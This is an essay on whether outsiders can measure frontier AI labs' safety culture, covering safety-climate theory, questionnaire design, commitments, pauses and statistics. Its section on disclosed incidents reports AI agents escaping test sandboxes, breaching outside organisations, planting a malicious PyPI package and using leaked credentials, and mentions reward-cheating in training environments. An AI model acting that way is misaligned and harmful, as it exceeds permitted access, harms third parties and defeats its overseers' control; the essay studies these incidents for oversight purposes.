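# Assessing the safety culture of frontier AI labs from outside

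## Safety culture, safety climate and what an outsider can see

Safety culture is the set of shared values, assumptions and habits that shapes how an organisation treats safety when safety conflicts with another goal, such as increasing output, meeting a deadline or saving money. For example, an engineer might find a fault two days before a launch, and staff must decide whether to delay it. Such decisions reveal the culture because almost any company will look after safety when it doesn't have to give up anything else.

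The idea of safety culture began in nuclear power and spread to oil rigs, hospitals and spaceflight. It is now relevant to frontier AI labs, the companies that develop AI models at or near the most capable level. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that when a company discovers worrying behaviour in one of its systems, the resulting risk depends largely on the company's processes for noticing and responding. Customers, governments and the public have a stake in those processes but mostly cannot see them. Can people outside a lab measure its safety culture well enough to rely on the result?

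### Origin and definition

The term "safety culture" dates from the Chernobyl accident. In 1986 the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), used it in a summary report on the agency's post-accident review. Use of the term spread faster than agreement on its meaning. In *Taming Prometheus*, a sociologist's review of the literature, Silbey (2009) counted more than 2,250 articles that used it between 2000 and 2007, compared with 570 in the decade before.

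The advisory group defined safety culture in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which makes nuclear plant safety "an overriding priority" and gets safety issues "the attention warranted by their significance". The IAEA's *Safety Culture* page uses a wider wording, with "protection and safety issues" instead of nuclear plant safety issues.

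The weak point in this definition is the word "significance". Silbey cites Constance Perin, who studied four nuclear plants and concluded that the central problem is judging significance in a particular context. Everyone can agree that a serious crack deserves serious attention and still disagree about whether a particular crack is serious. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's definition instead centres on a commitment "to emphasize safety over competing goals". The National Academies' *Safety Culture*, a chapter in a 2016 book on offshore oil and gas, presents this definition alongside others. The Commission's definition is more useful to an outsider, because a conflict between goals tends to leave traces, such as a postponed launch or an overruled objection.

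The advisory group called dedication and a questioning attitude intangible, and proposed to judge them by the tangible things they lead to. It expected that every organisation, if simply asked, would read the description and reply, "But this is what we do already". So the group added a long list of questions for self-examination, and warned against using them as a yes/no checklist, since people can carry out good practices mechanically.

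### Schein's three levels

Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at MIT, gave the standard account of which parts of a culture a visitor can observe. *Organizational Culture* (Schein, 1990) distinguishes three levels. Artefacts are whatever a visitor can see, hear or read: the office layout, how people address one another, company records, published statements of philosophy. Values are what members say they believe, including what they write into norms and charters. Underlying assumptions are beliefs the group no longer notices. They often began as values that worked well enough for so long that people stopped discussing them.

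At an AI lab, the published safety framework (the policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or pauses) is an artefact. A researcher who tells an interviewer that the company would delay a release after bad test results is stating a value. An assumption might be that some competitor will release the same capability within months anyway, so delay achieves nothing. Nobody would write that assumption into a policy, but it could determine more decisions than the policy does.

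In *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Schein wrote that data on artefacts, including public documents, are "easy to obtain but hard to interpret". Interviews reveal values, but Schein thought questionnaires do this less well, because their writers have to decide beforehand which dimensions matter and cannot know that without first studying the culture more deeply.

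Questionnaires cannot reveal assumptions. Guldenmund (2010), in *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture*, explains that people cannot see the core of their own culture, so asking them about it directly is no use. They notice it mainly when it contrasts with another culture or when somebody tries to change it. Schein looked for anomalies, where behaviour does not match declared values, and worked through them with insiders who wanted to understand them.

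Schein also described groups that agree on values and behaviour but later fall into serious conflict because their members never shared the underlying assumptions. He often saw this in mergers. A survey taken before the conflict would presumably have found a healthy company.

### Culture and climate

Questionnaires capture safety climate, which is what staff at a given time perceive to be the real priority of safety. As the National Academies explain, workers form this perception by watching how managers choose between production and safety. If supervisors ignore safety problems whenever work falls behind, staff conclude that safety ranks low, regardless of the official policy.

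Safety climate is much more informative than a slogan, but it is still a snapshot. Schein's *Sense and Nonsense about Culture and Climate* (1999) classes it as an artefact, which has to be explained by the values and assumptions that produce it. Survey results also depend on who answers. According to the National Academies, senior executives consistently rate safety culture higher than middle managers and frontline staff do, and ratings differ between professions and departments within one organisation. A single company average can therefore hide the gap an evaluator needs to find.

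Researchers often conflate safety culture with safety climate. Silbey found that much of the literature defines safety culture as shared values and assumptions but measures it with surveys of individual attitudes, which capture climate. Many published "culture scores" are therefore climate scores and make more sense when read that way.

### What a score has to do

Reliability is how consistent results are across repeated measurements or different assessors. Two auditors who interview the same staff and reach opposite verdicts have a reliability problem. Criterion validity is how well a score tracks an outcome that matters, such as accidents, and it is called predictive validity when the outcome comes later. Assessments can agree and still lack validity, as when two auditors both judge a refinery to be in good condition a month before it explodes.

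Reliability is harder to achieve with the methods that go deepest than with questionnaires, which at least present everyone with the same items. Guldenmund asks whether a second researcher at the same company would identify the same assumptions, and notes that Schein never explicitly addresses this.

Evidence on validity usually comes as a correlation coefficient, written *r*, which runs from −1 to +1. At +1 two quantities rise together in a perfect straight line, at −1 one falls steadily as the other rises, and at 0 they have no linear relation. The values in between are easy to misjudge. Suppose 100 plants take a climate survey and 10 of them have a serious accident in the following five years. Split the plants into the 50 with lower scores and the 50 with higher scores, and suppose that 8 of the accidents fall in the lower half and 2 in the upper half. Then 42 low scorers and 48 high scorers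 had no accident, and the correlation between a low score and an accident is

$$r = \frac{8 \times 48 - 42 \times 2}{\sqrt{50 \times 50 \times 10 \times 90}} = 0.2$$

Statisticians often square *r* to get the share of variation that a score accounts for. Here that share is only 4%, even though the low scorers had four times as many accidents as the other plants. But 42 of the 50 low scorers had no accidents, so predicting an accident at each low-scoring plant would be wrong 84% of the time. An insurer covering all 100 plants could make money from this survey, but it would be much less useful to a government deciding whether to trust one company.

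Poor reliability lowers the coefficient further. The observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the true correlation is 0.3, the survey's reliability is 0.8, and the accident record is so sparse that its reliability is only 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.19.

A predictive test also needs a score recorded before anything goes wrong. One exists for the Norwegian oil and gas installation Snorre Alpha, where staff took a safety culture survey in 2003, before a gas blowout in 2004. Antonsen's *Assessing Safety Culture* compares the survey with the investigations of the blowout.

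### Three positions for an outsider

How much of this an evaluator can attempt depends on their access. They may have only public information, an invitation from the lab, or legal power to compel disclosure.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits, points out that most third-party assessments of AI companies rely on public information. From this, an evaluator can see a company's artefacts and the values it chose to publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on their documents, and eight of them got 10% or less on risk culture. Anthropic got 50%, and the evidence cited was a commitment to periodic information-security training. A low score may mean that a company's safety culture is weak or just that the company hasn't written it down, and an evaluator cannot tell which from the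 documents.

Assessors whom a lab invites in can learn much more, including from governance records and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have both, and they list safety culture among the slower-changing things that need periodic deep review. They report that assessors currently get access to non-public material through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

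Schein doubted that anyone could decipher the deeper layers of a culture without the organisation's direct involvement. He identified three ways to gain access, which were becoming a true insider, negotiating a research role, or coming as a consultant whom the client has asked for help. He hypothesised that people explain what things really mean only once they find the visitor useful. Schein's consultant works for the client on a problem the client has defined, but an independent evaluator reports to somebody else, which gives staff who know this a reason to say less.

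When the law compels disclosure, the company no longer controls its scope. Silbey recounts how Scott Sagan used Freedom of Information Act petitions to get access to classified archives on American nuclear weapons. The system had seemed highly reliable because it had never had an unintended nuclear detonation. Sagan found repeated near misses, violated safety protocols and no sign that senior officers had learned from one incident to the next. Those officers seem unlikely to have volunteered this information on a questionnaire.

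But inspectors with the power to enter a site can still misjudge its safety. Silbey also describes a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia that federal workplace-safety inspectors had declared to be in good working order. After an explosion there, eight months after the disaster at the company's plant in Bhopal, their agency called the plant "an accident waiting to happen" and cited hundreds of longstanding violations.

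### The dispute over measurement

Some researchers think assessing safety culture is a matter of better instruments. They treat it as a set of variables that an assessor can score, compare and improve. The National Academies cite several meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) as evidence of a link between safety culture and fewer accidents and injuries. In the American nuclear industry, the regulator and an industry institute have settled on ten traits of a healthy culture and an assessment process that uses a climate survey. Even imperfect tools can be useful, because accident counts come too late to prevent those accidents, and the National Academies say that culture assessments "hold promise as leading indicators".

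Silbey rejects the premise that a culture can be isolated as a cause and adjusted, arguing that people make and remake it as they work. She also objects on political grounds that attitude surveys often examine the workers with the least authority and overlook unequal power and competing interests. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to AI under the heading "Culture is not an operating system". They argue that culture affects which safety actions people regard as legitimate, but that it can't be installed like a component and legitimacy alone is not enough. A junior pilot may feel free to overrule a senior one, but whether the override holds depends on whether the airline has already decided to accept a short-term loss. Kroll and colleagues also cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent was not authentic, so an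 evaluator learns very little from confirming that a lab has a designated critic.

Guldenmund warns that once a questionnaire exists, the people who score with it equate safety culture with whatever the questionnaire describes, just as people equate IQ with what the test measures.

The camps seem further apart on theory than on evidence. Schein, a critic of culture questionnaires, conceded that their scores correlate with organisational performance, but denied that anyone knew what the correlations were based on. Good results might come from coercive management rather than from the norms that the survey describes. An outsider may not need to know the cause while conditions stay the same. But when a new competitor or a much more dangerous product changes those conditions, whether the correlation holds depends on what produced it. This is a modest worry for a plant that has run one process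 for twenty years, but a serious one for a frontier AI lab, where conditions change with every generation of models.

The critics still judge cultures themselves. Kroll and colleagues list "permanent rush" and "no bad news" among the cultural hazards of the technology industry. Their evidence for the second is that Meta's chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News". The name is an artefact, and Schein would have wanted to know how the people who met in the room understood it. Still, if rush and silence are recognisable at all, an outsider can observe something about culture, even if no single number measures it.

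### Why AI labs are a hard case

Much of the evidence on safety culture comes from industries with many comparable sites. Researchers can compare hundreds of hospitals but only a handful of frontier labs. With twelve organisations, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level, and few correlations in the study of organisations are that strong. Assessors also have little practice. Organisational safety audits are not common in AI, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

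Culture scores are also hard to validate because there are few accidents to check them against. The National Academies observe that even on an oil rig, people get little feedback about safety, because accidents are rare and nobody sees the ones that were avoided. The catastrophes that many people fear from advanced AI have no accident record, and experts disagree about which of them are real risks, so it is unclear what outcome a culture score should predict. Kroll and colleagues object that AI is less novel than its developers suppose and that older industries have already faced its organisational hazards. They are probably right about the hazards, but familiar hazards do not supply the track record needed to validate a score.

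Frontier labs have grown fast, and their staff have scarce skills and can easily move to a rival. Schein thought that an organisation with frequent turnover or no common history may have no overarching culture, only the cultures of the groups inside it. Such a lab may not yet have a single safety culture, so an evaluator may do better to ask separately about the team that trains the models, the team that tests them and the executives who decide on release. Staff departures can also help outsiders, because former employees can talk about the lab as far as their contracts allow.

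## The behaviour an assessment should predict

Before testing how well a culture score predicts an outcome, an evaluator has to choose the outcome, and there is no obvious choice for a frontier AI lab.

### Why injuries and catastrophes will not serve

Industrial researchers usually test culture scores against injuries, which are common and which employers have to record. Injury counts measure personal safety, meaning everyday harm to workers such as falls, cuts and strained backs. Process safety is the prevention of rare, large accidents in a technical system, such as a fire after a tank overflows. Handrails and gloves prevent falls and cuts, but preventing an overflow takes working gauges, timely inspections and an operator willing to shut down a unit that is making money. A manager can halve the injury count without improving any of these. BP's Texas City refinery had an improving injury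 record before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005.

At an AI lab, the equivalent of workplace injury counts would be counts of everyday problems such as false answers, user complaints and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions). A lab can reduce all of these while the barriers around its test environments stay as weak as before. An evaluator who used these counts as the outcome to predict would repeat the mistake of judging safety by injury counts.

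Catastrophes will not serve either. No lab has caused one, so every lab has the same value on this outcome, and nothing can correlate with a constant. The clean record isn't very reassuring either. If nine labs each operate for five years without a catastrophe, the true rate per lab per year could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/45} \approx 0.064$$

For nine labs together, that is about one catastrophe every two years.

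Refinery engineers count smaller failures that could lead to a large one, such as minor leaks, overdue inspections and alarms that fail when tested. The closest equivalents an outsider might observe at an AI lab are broken commitments, skipped tests, resources that never arrive, security incidents and refusals to accept a costly delay.

### Commitments kept or dropped

A public commitment has a date and a wording, so anyone can compare it with later conduct. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* for 16 companies that had made eight voluntary commitments to the US government in 2023 or 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, using the original wording, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple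 lowest at 13%.

A company got a point only if it had published evidence, yet only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files of learned numbers that make up a trained model. Some of them may protect their weights well and prefer not to explain how. (The paper's abstract gives the average on this commitment as 17% and its results section as 22.9%. The company scores it reports fit the lower figure.)

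Some points were also too easy to get. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many of them because they make no audio or image models. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues chose to credit constructive steps even when a company's other actions contradicted them.

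Two of the researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 363 of 480, or 76%. They would have agreed on about half by chance if each had answered yes at about the rate in the final scores, so their agreement was roughly midway between chance and perfect. They attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording. For example, it is hard to judge whether a company has "empowered" its trust and safety team, and only Google and Inflection received that point.

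These scores would make a poor test of other ratings that rely on public documents. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the rest averaged 41%. They may behave better, or they may just have more people writing reports. Either way, a second rating based on the same reports would correlate with the first.

A pledge to stop development is a harder test because a lab that keeps it could lose its position in the market. In December 2025, 8 of 12 published safety frameworks included conditions for halting development, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Seven months later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Some had made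 a pause conditional on what competitors do. Reviewers for the index called the industry's retreat a "moving goalpost". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was at version 2.2 in December, and the company changed its pledge in version 3.0.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's general position in a November 2026 essay. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not get there first, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the essay at length.

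That is a serious argument, since a careful lab that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. It also makes the outcome hard to code, because a lab can't break a condition it removed before reaching it, or a promise it never made. DeepSeek, for example, has no published safety framework and so no pause pledge to weaken. An evaluator should therefore record what each lab promised, whether it complied, and when it loosened the promise. Loosening a condition just as the lab's models approach it is more worrying than doing so years earlier.

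Sometimes the condition attached to a commitment is met. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability. On 7 August 2026, the company determined that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, and that a significant number of workloads remained paused until they met a higher security standard. OpenAI appears to have kept this commitment, although the only evidence is its own post.

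### Tests completed before release

Labs publish test results when they release a model, and outside testers can confirm whether they had access before the release. A missing test is therefore one of the easier things to observe, but outsiders often can't tell why it is missing.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic left the UK's AI Security Institute out of testing before release, for the first time with one of its models, while similar American organisations got access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the institute had recently recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs in its tests of agents with internet access, and that 17 of the 19 involved the previous model, Mythos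 5.

Anthropic had not publicly explained why it skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It may have been avoiding a critical examiner, but ITPro reports fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. If that trend explains the decision, it has more to do with national politics than with safety culture.

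Completed tests can mislead too. OpenAI and Anthropic could both have scored full marks on a checklist of completed tests, yet their tests missed problems in their models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained for long-running tasks, that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access to it. In September 2026, Anthropic reviewed incidents of its own and wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

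OpenAI's case also suggests that a deadline of public release is too late, because staff were already using the model. The Future of Life Institute wants the company to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use begins. Outsiders could check this only if labs disclosed when internal use began.

### Resources promised and delivered

Safety research on large models and the products that earn money both need compute (processing capacity). How a lab divides its compute between them is therefore a direct measure of its priorities, but labs keep that figure confidential.

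In mid-2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its compute to a new "superalignment" team that would work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Less than a year later, in May 2024, the team's two heads, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI disbanded it. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, quotes Leike as saying that the team had been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew's summary of a later *New Yorker* investigation, the team got only around 1–2% of the company's compute, on the oldest hardware. Chief executive Sam Altman told the magazine that OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

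These figures mean that OpenAI delivered at most a tenth of its pledge only if both percentages are of the same total. The 2023 announcement promised 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured "to date", over four years, and the company's total kept growing. If the total had tripled by the time of the measurement, 2% of it would equal 6% of the 2023 stock. If the company also meant to build up the team's share gradually, the shortfall by May 2024 could have been much smaller than tenfold. There was very probably still a shortfall, because Leike, one of the people the compute was meant for, complained of not getting it. Measuring it would require usage figures from OpenAI.

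Outsiders learned even this much only through a resignation and then a leak, and they got the number long after the team had gone. That is too slow to test an assessment of a company that changes every few months.

Labs volunteer some figures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, beginning in April 2026. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it monitors. Both figures are substantial, but neither company had promised them beforehand, and both published them while explaining their responses to security incidents. A pledge that stated a total, followed by quarterly reports on how it was used, would be far easier to check.

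### Incidents disclosed

Incidents at AI labs are the closest equivalent to leaks at a refinery. In 2026, several labs' agents (models that act on computers by themselves) broke into systems they had no permission to enter. The way the public learned of these break-ins shows that a raw count of incidents means little.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability and had breached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Two of the three had not noticed, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached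 Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*.

In the worst of these cases, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to solve a hacking exercise without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

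On 9 September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which dated from January. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. Staff came across the missing records while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluation group that was going to investigate. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. It also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures, in which the models believed their targets were simulated. By September it thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief, despite considerable evidence that the internet they were using was real.

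So the number of known incidents from this set of tests went from zero to three to four in seven weeks, although all four break-ins had already happened. The published count is a product:

$$\text{disclosed} = \text{occurred} \times \text{share found} \times \text{share published}$$

The number of incidents a lab reports depends on how many it finds and publishes, as well as how many it has. A lab that has ten incidents, finds three and publishes one looks four times safer than a lab that has four and finds and publishes them all. The number also depends on what the lab tests, since all four of Anthropic's incidents happened in cybersecurity evaluations and a lab that never tested its models' hacking ability could not have had them.

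The timing of each step is probably more informative than the total. Anthropic took nine days after OpenAI's disclosure to find and publish three incidents, but about seven months to find the one from January. An evaluator can also record whether a lab corrects its account when the correction makes the lab look worse, as Anthropic's did. These measures don't help assess a lab that never searches for incidents.

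Anthropic has also reported problems earlier in development. During an overhaul in April, it flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Some tasks were broken, and some rewards could be earned by cheating. By that spring, the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. Refineries have similar problems with overdue inspections and ignored alarms. If every lab published such numbers each quarter, they might be the best outcome measure available. For now, labs choose when to release them, and a lab that admits to a fault may look worse than one that never checked.

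### Delays that cost something

A delay that sets a lab back comes closest to the conflict that defines safety culture, because the lab gives up progress for safety. It is good evidence only when a lab that cared less about safety would not have accepted the same setback.

In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that they had paused some training. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. It wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. News reports made the pauses sound broader. For example, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that Anthropic had "paused training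 of unreleased models for several weeks". An evaluator relying on press reports would record a bigger sacrifice than the companies described.

Both pauses came after the break-ins, when continuing as before would have been hard to defend. Earlier in the year, without pressure from a public scandal, Anthropic had frozen all changes to its production training environments for roughly a month, and in February it had thrown away three days of training on one model after seeing signs of cheating. Those decisions are better evidence of its ordinary priorities. But the company described them at the end of August, in a post about its response to the incidents, and outsiders have no list of the times it decided to carry on.

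The clearest unforced case came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic moved the start from November to January to give itself time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei (2026) had argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies must improve their models more slowly.

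Amodei called the six weeks Anthropic gave up "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland, whose group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts AI progress, reports that the group used its model to estimate a median delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, which is probably a slight underestimate. The group reasons that research continues while pretraining waits. The two claims are compatible, because Anthropic may lose weeks to its competitors even if dangerous capabilities arrive only days later.

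In the same essay Amodei committed Anthropic, as an experiment, to waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. The forecasters expect that this rule, if it stayed in force as AI takes over AI research, would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Their numbers are uncertain, and they want a much longer pause, but the length of a delay is clearly a bad guide to its effect.

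The cost to the company is also uncertain. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading proves little, especially as the essay contained other proposals, but an evaluator cannot assume that a publicly announced delay hurts the company. Outsiders also cannot see the original schedule, so a lab that missed its start date because it was short of chips could claim that it had delayed out of caution. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Predictable pacing would also give evaluators a baseline, because a lab that had published its schedule and conditions for proceeding could not reinterpret a delay afterwards.

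### Too few labs for a correlation

Suppose that evaluators solved all these problems and had one good culture score and one good conduct score for each of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index. The correlation between the two would have to exceed about 0.67 to be significant, compared with 0.58 for twelve organisations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, the standard approximation gives

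$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(0.3)}\right)^2 + 3 \approx 85$$

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance. There are nowhere near 85 frontier labs.

| Organisations | Smallest significant correlation | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (the index) | 0.67 | 12% |
| 16 (the White House study) | 0.50 | 20% |
| 30 | 0.36 | 36% |
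| 85 | 0.21 | 80% |

With nine labs and a true correlation of 0.3, the observed correlation would be negative about one time in five, which would suggest that a better culture goes with worse conduct. A positive correlation would have to be more than twice the true value to be significant, so a significant positive result would overstate the relationship. Researchers are also more likely to find a pattern by luck if they test more outcomes. With five independent outcomes, none truly related to the score, they would find at least one significant correlation 23% of the time.

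Scoring the same labs repeatedly adds little information, because a lab that scores well in one round will usually score well in the next. Ten rounds of ratings for nine labs give 90 data points, but if culture scores and conduct scores each correlate at 0.9 between any two rounds, those points carry about as much information as 11 independent labs. The labs also influence each other. Anthropic searched for break-ins because OpenAI had disclosed one, and the two companies announced their training pauses within two weeks of each other.

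Nobody can yet validate a culture score statistically using AI labs alone. Evaluators can borrow evidence from other industries, where the outcome is often the number of injuries. They can also make dated predictions about single decisions, which will not produce a correlation but can expose a bad assessment. For example, Anthropic's next pretraining run is due to start in January 2027. An evaluator could write down now which security and alignment improvements the company ought to demonstrate first, then check whether it starts the run without them.

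## How safety-climate questionnaires are built and scored

Much of the evidence evaluators can borrow from other industries comes from safety-climate questionnaires. Staff rate a few dozen statements on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and researchers turn the ratings into a score for a factory, a hospital or a bank. The meaning of that score depends on how the researchers wrote the statements and combined the answers.

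### The first questionnaire

Dov Zohar, an Israeli psychologist, published the first safety-climate questionnaire in 1980. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Organizational Climate and Safety* (2011), Zohar gave 40 statements to a random sample of 20 production workers in each of 20 Israeli factories. The statements covered eight dimensions: management's attitude to safety, the importance of safety training, the effect of the required work pace, the level of risk, the status of the safety officer, the status of the safety committee, and the effects of safe conduct on promotion and on social standing. Several of these concern trade-offs, such as whether careful workers get promoted more slowly, and workers' views on them can show priorities that a factory's official safety messages leave out.

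Zohar checked the scores against safety inspectors' judgement. Inspectors ranked the factories within each type of industry by their safety practices and accident-prevention programmes, and factories with better climate scores tended to rank higher. This evidence was encouraging but limited, because each ranking covered only a few of the 20 factories and relied on inspectors' opinions rather than accident records.

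### The Nordic questionnaire

Researchers from the five Nordic countries began work on a more rigorous questionnaire in 2003. *Nordic Safety Climate Questionnaire (NOSACQ-50)* (Kines, Lappalainen and colleagues, 2011) describes the result, which has 50 items in seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Items |
|---|---|
| Management's safety priority, commitment and competence | 9 |
| Management's empowerment of staff on safety | 7 |
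| Management's fairness when handling accidents and near misses | 6 |
| Workers' commitment to safety | 6 |
| Workers' safety priority and refusal to accept risk | 7 |
| Communication, learning and trust in colleagues' competence | 8 |
| Trust that safety systems work | 7 |

The Nordic questionnaire is now one of the standard tools. NFA's *The Nordic Occupational Safety Climate Questionnaire* (2026), a summary from the Danish research centre that distributes it, reports more than 50 language versions, 950 studies and 140,000 respondents.

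One item states that management encourages employees to follow the safety rules even when the schedule is tight. Another states that "we who work here" break the rules to finish on time. The researchers chose "we" because they wanted each respondent to report on the group as an observer instead of describing personal attitudes.

Each answer gets 1 to 4 points. For a negative statement, such as the one about breaking rules, the scorer subtracts the points from 5, so that "strongly agree" earns 1 point instead of 4. The scorer then averages each person's answers within a dimension, and averages those results across the group.

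Writing good items was harder. The team started with 67 and asked six people who knew nothing about safety research to match the 41 about the workgroup to the dimensions they were meant to measure. On average, they matched only 52% correctly. After revisions, 753 construction workers filled in the questionnaire. The team excluded 93 of them, about one in eight, because they answered positive and negative statements in much the same way, apparently without noticing that some were reversed. The team also dropped the middle answer, "neither agree nor disagree", after finding that it often failed to work as a midpoint.

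### Why scales disagree about the number of factors

Researchers use factor analysis to decide which items belong together. They calculate the correlation between every pair of items and look for groups of correlated items that a few unobserved quantities, called factors, could explain. If workers who agree that managers stop dangerous jobs also tend to agree that managers pay promptly for repairs, both items may reflect one factor, management commitment.

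Researchers partly choose how many factors to report. When Kines and colleagues analysed their items about management, one standard rule indicated one factor and another indicated four. Two of the four differed mainly in whether their items were worded positively or negatively. The team settled on three factors, whose correlations with each other ranged from 0.83 to 0.86. Other researchers could reasonably have reported a single factor from the same answers.

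Other researchers had already reduced Zohar's eight dimensions. Brown and Holmes gave the 40 items to American workers in 1986 and found that three factors fitted better. Dedobbeleer and Béland then used nine items on construction sites in Maryland and found two factors. The ILO Encyclopaedia leaves open whether their statistical method explains the difference. Their items also differed from the earlier ones, and nine items could hardly have produced eight factors. Huang, Tsai and Wang (2019), in *A Model for Promoting Occupational Safety and Health in Taiwan's Hospitals*, list a later scale with seven dimensions. Beus (2019) recommended that everyone adopt one definition and one measure, but Curcuruto, in *Safety Climate In High Safety Maturity Organisations*, still finds no common set of dimensions.

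Management commitment still recurs across questionnaires. Kines and colleagues cite a review that found it among the most commonly assessed themes. *Exploring Typical and Atypical Safety Climate Perceptions of Practitioners* (Hon and Liu, 2016) lists it among the common factors in construction, an industry that also has no agreed factor structure. This is probably because managers control schedules, budgets and promotions, so staff watch them to learn what the company actually rewards. But researchers also reuse items from older scales, so a theme can persist because it was in the first questionnaire.

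### Consistency and comparability

Internal consistency is how closely the items in a scale go together. Researchers usually report it as Cronbach's alpha. If a scale has $J$ items with equal variances and an average correlation of $\bar r$ between them, then

$$\alpha = \frac{J\bar r}{1+(J-1)\bar r}$$

With an average correlation of 0.3 between items, three items give an alpha of 0.56 and ten give 0.81. The usual minimum is 0.70, so a researcher can often reach it just by adding similar items. The seven Nordic scales had alphas between 0.71 and 0.87 in their first trial.

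Short scales save time but lose detail. Hahn and Murphy (2008), in *A short scale for measuring safety climate*, validated a six-item scale in hospitals and the nuclear industry. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *The development and validation of the Chinese safety climate scale*, report that when earlier researchers shortened a 16-item scale about top management, an eight-item version kept 57% of the original's statistical information and a four-item version kept 30%.

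A high alpha does not mean that colleagues agree, that they would give the same answers next month, or that scores from different places are comparable. Comparing scores requires measurement invariance, which means that people who perceive the same climate give the same answers whichever group they belong to. Kines and colleagues found several items that failed this test across the five countries. They removed nine items about management but kept the faulty workgroup items because too few would have remained without them, and they advised caution in comparing countries.

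This problem could arise at AI labs even if all staff answer in the same language. One team may take "safety" to mean preventing a model from giving offensive answers, while another takes it to mean preventing a catastrophe. Two labs could then get the same score even though their staff were rating different things.

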